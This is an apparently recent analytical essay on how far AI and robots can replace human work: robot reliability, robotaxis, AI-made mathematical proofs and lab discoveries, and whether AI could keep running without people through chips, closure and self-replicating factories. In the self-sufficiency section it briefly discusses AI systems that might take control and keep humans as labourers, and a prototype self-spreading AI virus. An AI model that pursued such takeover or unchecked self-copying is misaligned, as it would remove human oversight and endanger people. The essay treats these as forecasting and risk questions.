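Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, describes a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. If each action independently succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would finish the task 54% of the time. To finish nine times out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per action. The video shows one successful run, so we can't tell from it how often the robot fails.

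The meaning of a 99% reliability claim also depends on what counts as a step. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports such a claim from the company Generalist. Sunday's 99.1% is for a whole garment, which involves many movements. At that rate, a basket of 20 garments would contain at least one failure about one time in six. A failed fold leaves a crumpled shirt, and the robot can carry on with the next one, but a failure while securing a roof could ruin all the work that came after it.

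Recovering from errors can improve a robot's results as much as making fewer of them. If a robot notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). A robot that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Sunday's robot repairs some of its errors, for example by picking up clothes that fall on the floor, and its 99.1% includes attempts in which it recovered without help.

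Real errors are not independent. A robot that can't grip one kind of duvet may fail in every home that has one and do well elsewhere, so the formula underestimates its success rate in easy homes and overestimates it in difficult ones. The formula also assumes the robot knows which steps to take, but someone improvising a repair also has to work out the steps.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most widely deployed machines that do most of a recognisable human job in public, though robot vacuum cleaners are more numerous. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to state data, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty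 Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

Self-driving cars have an easier physical task than household robots in one important respect, because a good driver avoids touching anything. Roads also have lanes, signs and shared rules, and Waymo chooses which areas to serve and maps them in advance. When the software's confidence is low, the car can often slow down or stop, although stopping in the wrong place is dangerous.

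Waymo also relies on people whom passengers don't see. Depot staff clean, charge and repair the vehicles, and remote workers can answer a car's requests for advice about a confusing scene while its software continues to drive. A small amount of remote help per car was enough on ordinary days. But in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights, and so many cars requested confirmation at once that some waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

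### From homes to Mars

Other machines rely on people in different ways, and the machines in the harshest places do not necessarily have the most autonomy.

| Place | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Home | The humanoid robot NEO does basic chores | Remote staff supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks |
| Open-pit mine | Driverless trucks carry ore along mapped roads | Controllers assign work, and mechanics refuel and repair the trucks |
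| Dairy farm | Milking robots clean and milk cows that walk into a stall | Farmers fetch reluctant cows, respond to alarms and maintain the robots |
| Antarctic station in winter | A small turbine powers automatic instruments | Summer crews bring fuel and service the equipment |
| Mars | Rovers drive around obstacles and collect measurements | Teams on Earth plan the work and diagnose faults |

Homes are difficult for robots because every home is different and people keep moving things. 1X advertises its home robot NEO for $20,000 and says that US deliveries start in 2026. Market Business News reports that owners can book remote supervision for jobs the robot cannot manage, so an early buyer's robot would still depend partly on human labour.

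A mine can be hotter, dustier and more dangerous than a home, but its owners can reorganise it for machines. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto's driverless trucks follow mapped routes that the company keeps clear of ordinary traffic, while controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 km away. Dairy farms standardise work on a smaller scale by bringing each cow to the same stall. Soft fruit is harder to standardise, and people still pick most of it by hand. Machines cannot yet do every task in mines or on farms.

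The British Antarctic Survey no longer keeps people at its Halley station in winter because of cracks in the ice shelf, but automated equipment there continues to collect scientific data. This works because the equipment does a narrow job and needs no food or heated living quarters. It doesn't build or enlarge the station, and a serious fault may have to wait until people return. A winter crew can clear snow, fix a generator and improvise a missing part, which is closer to what settlers had to do.

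Rovers work where no human has ever lived, so in one sense machines have already gone beyond the human range. But rovers still depend heavily on people. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, too long for anyone to steer moment by moment, so engineers send plans in advance and the rover handles some of the driving itself. In December 2016, the mechanism that pushes the drill forward on NASA's Curiosity rover stopped working reliably. Engineers spent more than a year finding another way to drill, tested it on a duplicate rover in California, and had Curiosity press the drill into the rock with its robotic arm. The rover successfully drilled again in May 2018.

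An AI system might eventually do much of what the engineers did, since they worked out the new method through reasoning and tests. But it would still need an arm that could reach the rock and press hard enough. Curiosity happened to have one, and nothing on Mars could have made a replacement.

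## Scientific discovery

The engineers who got Curiosity drilling again worked much as scientists do. Scientists choose a question, form a hypothesis, design and run a test, judge the result and convince others. They often go back a step or do two at once. It still helps to look at each step separately, because AI systems are much better at some than at others.

### Choosing a question

AI's most famous discoveries so far are in mathematics, and people chose nearly all the questions. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed that problem in 1946, and Thomas Bloom has collected hundreds of his other problems on a website. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According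 to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

Choosing a question also involves checking whether someone has already answered it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on Bloom's website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed. Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) were more careful. They ran an agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom listed as open, used AI to screen the answers, and had human experts examine the answers that remained.

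None of these projects tested whether an AI system can pick a question worth years of other people's work. For now, AI developers depend on questions that people share, and people may start to share fewer of them. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. In October, three computer scientists hurried to publish a result related to the Unique Games Conjecture, an important claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, because they had heard that an AI proof was coming (*As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

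### Forming a hypothesis

AI systems are good at coming up with initial ideas. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas.

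When people and AI systems work together, it is often hard to tell who had the important idea. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account, in which he suggested combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A computer has checked the proof, but that check doesn't show who contributed what.

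It can also be hard to tell what an AI contributed to a laboratory discovery. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case is evidence of what AI can do with experts rather than alone. Experiments can show whether the enzymes work as claimed, but to find out what Claude contributed, someone would have to compare its proposals with everything the group had given it.

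Two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, have made a more serious complaint about OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They allege that the company accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies this.

### Designing and running a test

In mathematics, a proof takes the place of an experiment. The most transparent test of whether AI can produce important proofs alone is Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so a computer could check every step.

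GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Erdős problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
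| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved none of the other problems in 172 attempts. The successful attempts were cheap, but Epoch spent over $220,000 including the failures, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra did much better on some problems than on others, so more attempts at the same budget might not have helped much.

These results understate what Astra can do, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. OpenAI's disproof of the conjecture about points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on an earlier theorem that nobody had yet translated. The results are also out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release.

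OpenAI says that most of the math results it released came from a single procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, one of which people also edited for readability. Outsiders can check the proofs but not the claim about how the model produced them, since OpenAI has released neither the model nor its prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until others can repeat the work.

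In biology, AI still relies on people to run most tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules and two outside laboratories tested them. At least one design worked for 14 of the targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs attached, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. Anthropic made this comparison itself, but the outside tests are better evidence than a model's predictions would be.

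In machine-learning research, agents can run the experiments too. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at designing experiments. They tested promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped the ideas when the results were weak. One agent had set aside about 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours.

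### Judging the result

A scientist has to judge whether a result is correct and whether it matters. In mathematics, Lean has made it much easier to judge whether a result is correct. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Alpöge's proof fills about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code and expressed "full confidence" in the proof a day after he announced it.

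The kernel does not check whether the code matches the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code and paper differ for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

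Many of OpenAI's October results lacked even this check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Experts had barely started reading the 722 manuscripts, so the small number of withdrawals does not yet show that the results are reliable.

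Judging whether a result matters is harder. In November, OpenAI published a long paper on how fast computers can multiply tables of numbers. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one step seemed to solve a different problem, open since the early 1970s, about the number of logic gates needed to tell whether a list contains duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not presented this step as a discovery. Nobody has yet confirmed the solution. If it is correct, a model proved an important theorem that people then had to find in the paper.

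Poor judgement was also the main weakness of the agents in the machine-learning study. Each could ask other AI systems to review its drafts, and these reviews raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made. But the reviews mixed serious problems with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. After several detectors had failed, one agent concluded that no detector of that kind could work, which one of the experts called a "huge leap".

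### Convincing others

The researchers who had supplied the two machine-learning questions reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the reviewers found them very hard to read even after the agents had rewritten them.

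Mathematicians also complain that OpenAI's papers are hard to understand. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz has worked on for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The next day, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the release's proofs had yet been understood by a human.

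A Lean check can convince mathematicians that a theorem is true, but they also want to know why, since the reasons often help them solve other problems. Aaronson expects some of these proofs to have practical uses once people understand the new ideas, though he knows of no direct uses so far. He adds that people could instead leave the understanding to AI. Moshkovitz has already used Astra to piece together claims scattered through the Unique Games paper. If AI systems can read and build on one another's proofs, mathematics could keep advancing even when people can't follow it, but people would have trouble deciding which results to use.

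Some claims have no public evidence. On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists check whether it is correct.

### How much AI research is automatic

AI companies measure and report their own progress in automating research. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still choose what it works on.

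Both companies could be right even though the agents in the machine-learning study failed. Much AI research involves improving something a computer can measure, such as how fast a model trains. Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases of agents beating human experts at such work. They do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

The study has other limits. It covered only two questions, used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and could not include Anthropic's strongest model because the company restricts its use for AI research. Some of the main researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the model failed in similar ways but was better at finding realistic data. The study is good evidence that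 agents in mid-2026 could not be trusted with an open-ended project, but with models improving this fast, it gives little indication of how long that will last.

### When ideas are cheap

An AI system can think of a thousand hypotheses in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out which are true. Better ideas reduce the number of tests. If each protein design works with probability *p*, and designs succeed or fail independently, the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

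*n* = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − *p*).

A laboratory has to test 18 designs at a success rate of 12.5%, the middle of the range that Anthropic considers typical, but only seven at 30%, which is within the range Claude achieved. Testing fewer designs saves materials and labour, but perhaps little time, because laboratories often test many designs at once, and a round of seven takes about as long as a round of 18. Better ideas save more time when each experiment depends on the last, since they can reduce the number of rounds.

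AI can also speed up the analysis between experiments. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a laboratory's raw measurements of chemical samples. The model finished two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity of one sample at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. But a chemist first had to make the samples and run them through the instruments.

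Some experiments need equipment that takes decades to build. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. Other experiments take a long time because they measure slow processes. A trial of whether a drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however quickly an AI system designed the drug. Anthropic has started a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases, but R&D World notes that the company has not said what it would do with promising candidates, which would normally go on to clinical trials.

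Mathematics has far fewer delays of this kind. On 16 October, OpenAI's models produced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain computations have to be. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that there was a Lean version by the next day. Machine learning is in between, since its experiments run on computers but can be expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly.

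Simulations can replace some experiments, especially where scientists have already collected a lot of data. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had spent decades measuring them. A new field lacks such data, so its researchers need to do more experiments for each idea.

### Extending a field and founding one

The founders of a scientific field have to supply the questions, methods and standards of evidence that scientists who extend the field can take from others. In 1866, Gregor Mendel published the ratios he had found in his pea plants. His experiments were sound, but other biologists largely ignored the results until 1900, and genetics became a science only when other people saw how to use them.

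AI systems can extend mature fields, but some of their results have relied heavily on recent human work. After OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had originally said that the research problems involved had seen no progress for at least a decade.

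Later proofs seem more original. Moshkovitz wrote that the Unique Games proof uses a "completely new bizarre code". On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* × *n* table of numbers. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the calculation needs at least about *e*^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, where *c* is a constant, and that OpenAI's proof gives a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^*n* operations, so a wide gap remains between it and the proven minimum.

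Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the recent results share a framework drawn from the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. If mathematicians confirm this, AI systems will have built a general method as well as solved separate problems. That would be a step towards founding a field, though so far they have used the method to answer questions people had already asked.

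In Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people still have to think outside the box in which AI searches for answers. He also says that a meaningful change in how people do science "is not really happening yet". That claim is hard to defend for mathematics after the autumn of 2026. His first point is stronger, because people supplied the question in almost every case above.

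Most scientists spend their careers extending an existing field, and few start a new one. AI systems could therefore fill most scientific roles without doing so. They would have to start new fields to widen the human niche as people did when they invented chemistry or genetics, and it would be harder to tell whether they had succeeded. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof within an existing theory, but researchers find out whether a new set of concepts is useful only by working with it, often for years.

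## Keeping itself running without people

A scientist depends on other people for food, buildings and equipment, but humanity as a whole provides these for itself. AI systems still depend on people to mine the materials for their chips, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail. An AI system could therefore do every job in an office and still fail the strict ecological test of a niche, which is to survive and reproduce.

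### Two definitions of self-sufficiency

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR turns this test into a milestone for forecasters. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and industry, that, if every human suddenly died, could keep making copies of themselves until they approached hard physical limits.

A population of AI systems without people would first have to keep its power on, using robots to repair the grid and the buildings around its chips. It could then make some extra copies of itself by rewriting its software to run on less hardware, but those savings would run out. After that, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch circuits into them with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, it would need substitutes for scarce materials,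 ways to live with its own heat and pollution, and protection against geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's systems clearly can't do all this.

In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic's Jack Clark describes a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to spread. The virus, one of several tests of self-copying software, ran on computers that people had already built and powered. Copying a model takes minutes, but building another computer requires mines, chemical plants and chip factories. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody made more, only about a third would still work after ten years, however many copies of the software there were.

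Cotra's milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. AI might be able to run every power station through robots while power companies still employed people to do it. If those people died, the AI systems might not manage to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage because she wants a milestone that brings out disagreements about the future, including how long automation would take once AI could do the work. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as it can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and likes new technology, companies could take over slow suppliers, and earlier AI systems would already have automated much of the work.

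She also chose this milestone because of its connection to human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But they might take control earlier and keep people alive to do physical work, so she warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar test for AGI in December 2024. In Coinlive's translation, he defines AGI as AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and the AI was uploaded into robot bodies. He accepts that this would be very hard to measure.

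Buterin's definition assumes that the AI has robot bodies, so it concerns only ability. An AI system could meet it while the world had only a few thousand useful robots, but that system would not meet Cotra's. Conversely, a network of mines, power stations and chip factories might meet Cotra's milestone if it could keep copying itself without courts, hospitals or music, though few people would call that continuing civilisation. Cotra's milestone therefore requires AI to do a great deal of industrial work, but not to fill every human role.

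### Why 99% is not enough

Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make. If machines make a share *c* of their parts, people have to supply the remaining 1 − *c*. Each tonne of imported parts therefore supports

1 / (1 − *c*)

tonnes of output.

| Closure | Imports needed for 100 tonnes of output | Output per tonne of imports |
|---|---|---|
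| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 100 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports |

Raising closure from 90% to 99% lets the same imports support ten times as much output, which matters a great deal to an investor. But at 99% the system still stops when its imported parts run out, and it can't double its output unless imports double or closure rises.

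Measuring closure by weight can also make a system look more independent than it is. A robot's processor weighs very little, but the robot can't work without it. This matters especially for an AI population, because chips are among the hardest parts to make and the AI runs on them.

The same arithmetic applies to labour. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could all move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Binder expects that someone would have automated the last task by then. This is a good argument that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not prevent rapid growth. It doesn't show that the economy could run without people, because if everyone died, nobody would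 do the remaining task, and the other 19 could stop as a result.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team worked out what full closure would require on the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an earlier NASA working group that considered making a million tons of solar cells there. An ordinary 100-ton plant would have needed 6,000 years, but a plant that first built more plants could finish far sooner, which made the idea attractive.

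*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the team's design for a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon. Its robots would pave a platform, put up a canopy of solar cells and unpack equipment for processing lunar soil, making parts and assembling them. After a year of setting up, the seed would produce its own weight in machinery every year.

If each factory builds one copy of itself a year, there are 2^(*T* − 1) factories after *T* years. If all *N* factories work together on the next one, they finish it in 1/*N* of a year, and it can start building sooner. The total then grows about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling.

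| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each factory copies itself (tons a year) | Output if factories cooperate (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 15 | 30 | 1,638,400 | 183,542,600 |

The team claims that output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years". These are working years, which their table equates with 20 calendar years, probably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the Moon's two-week nights. The calculation assumes the one-year copying time and complete closure, so it shows how much the factory could produce if replication worked, but it isn't evidence that replication would work.

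Most of the difficulty is in closure, which the team divided into matter, energy and information. The factory must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each and make them fast enough. It must also generate its own power and control its own work. Filling one gap can open others, since a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose each kind of part requires, on average, *m* new kinds. A factory that starts with *K* kinds will then need

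*K*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *K* / (1 − *m*)

kinds in total, provided *m* is less than 1. With *m* at 0.5, a list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000, and with *m* at 0.9 it grows to 10,000. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

The list must be finite, because the world's industry already makes all its own machines, though people do much of the work. But the team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient set of machines "remains unknown".

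Freitas and Gilbreath's team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of the elements it needed from 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product. To get all of them, the team's own 18-element design would need 45 kilograms per kilogram of product. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms, because some of those elements are very rare in lunar soil. The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10%. These "vitamin parts" are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

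Nobody has built such a factory. A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), begins with machines that can't fully copy themselves and raises closure in stages. It would require landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, with people on Earth operating the machines remotely at first. In a lunar plan that Clark summarises, the first of six generations of machinery makes gases, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the last makes all its electronics locally. Chips seem to be among the last things a machine economy could make for itself, both in space and on Earth.

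### How fast automated industry could double

Binder estimates how quickly industry on Earth could copy itself if AI and robots did all the work. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out.

If a single industry has $100 of equipment, makes $90 of new equipment a year and loses $10 of the old to wear, its stock grows by 80% a year as long as the owners reinvest everything. Binder's calculation extends this to all the industries at once and finds the mix of output that grows fastest. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of self-copying machines also influenced the NASA team, worked out how to find the maximum growth rate.

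Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double in size about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories would have no one to work in them. He assumes AI that can do all the work and robots that cost about $30,000 each, but no other new technology. Changing these assumptions in several ways slows growth but doesn't stop it.

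- If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.
- If the economy gave up fossil fuels at today's costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one.
- If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran no harder than they do now, doubling would take just over two years, according to Binder's longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*.

Growth would be slower at first, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models an automated sector that receives outside investment *I* each year and reinvests its own output, so that it grows at a rate *g*. If *I* is constant and the sector starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is

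*K* = (*I*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

With *g* at 0.7 (doubling about once a year) and $1 billion of outside investment a year, the sector would own about $46 billion of capital after five years, from a total outside investment of only $5 billion. Outside investment affects how large the sector is at any time but not how fast it eventually grows. This holds only if the sector can make everything it needs. Otherwise, the supply of imported parts has to grow at the same rate as the sector.

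*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several kinds of economic model and also finds that full automation would greatly speed up growth, even if only production is automated and research is not. But all these calculations assume full automation. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

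Readers of Binder's analysis also disputed whether the most advanced chips would be a bottleneck. Binder replied that chipmaking accounts for too little of the economy's equipment to slow it much, and that an industry with long delays can compensate by building more at once. He admitted he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger category. That is a reasonable worry, because a small industry can delay a large one if nothing can replace its product. The 2017 tables also predate mass production with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits.

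### Chips and the people who make them

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer than Cotra does. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they discuss whether AI could run everything that goes into making a chip.

The supply chain has many suppliers as well as many stages. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines, using mirrors from Germany and light sources from California. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from the purest quartz, most of which comes from around one town in North Carolina. When a hurricane flooded the area in September 2024, the mines closed, and people had to repair roads and power lines to reopen them. A self-sufficient population of AI systems would have to make such repairs throughout the chain, including at suppliers that produce one cheap chemical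 or valve.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate these small suppliers than to automate chip factories. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Developers once wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but later trained a single language model to write code, converse and answer questions. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern, so that one kind of robot could do the mining, maintenance and construction that nobody had automated separately. If she is right, the number of suppliers matters less than the cost of teaching a robot each new job.

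Lee's strongest objection concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before any disaster, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI systems may also learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

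Lee doubts that automating chip factories further would be profitable. He suspects that they have already automated most routine work and keep their remaining staff because machines break in unexpected ways. But Cotra points to the shortage of factories. AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and automation could make it easier to open factories in places without enough trained workers.

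Her first reply is convincing for TSMC, which has the money and the motive, but weaker for its smaller suppliers. Her second reply has some support from AI's recent success at learning unfamiliar games by trial and error. But trials are much slower in a chip factory. A wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced factory, so the final test can come long after the step that caused a fault. A population relearning chipmaking after losing its human experts would have to succeed before too many of its existing chips wore out.

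However, an AI population might not need the most advanced chips. Older kinds are easier to make, but use more power for the same work. Similarly, the NASA team's design came closer to full closure by using fewer elements. An AI population that switched to simpler hardware could shorten its supply chain, but it would run fewer copies of itself on the same amount of electricity.

### Building the robots and the factories

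Even with capable software, someone has to make the machines. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most parts are plentiful. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Today's supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

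Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people run the factories, so production could grow faster after the first few years if robots helped build other robots.

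Lee worries less about how many robots companies make than about how long they last. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has failed. Once production has been steady for a while, the number of working robots is roughly yearly production multiplied by working life. At 10 million robots a year, a five-year life gives a fleet of 50 million, while a one-week life gives only about 190,000. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If demand surged on schedule, the robot fleet could reach that number by the mid-2030s, but only with durable robots.

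Chip factories take longer to build than robot factories. TSMC began work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Binder's estimate for an automated economy allows only three to six months for a typical building, because he imagines robot crews working day and night. That seems possible for a warehouse, but a chip factory also needs hundreds of delicate machines installed and adjusted, and many of those machines have long waiting lists.

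Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might avoid this route by directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells are made of common elements and build all their own parts, so full closure is possible on a very small scale. But nobody knows how to make cells do the work of a data centre, and Lee suspects the technology would take decades to develop.

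### Ten years or fifty

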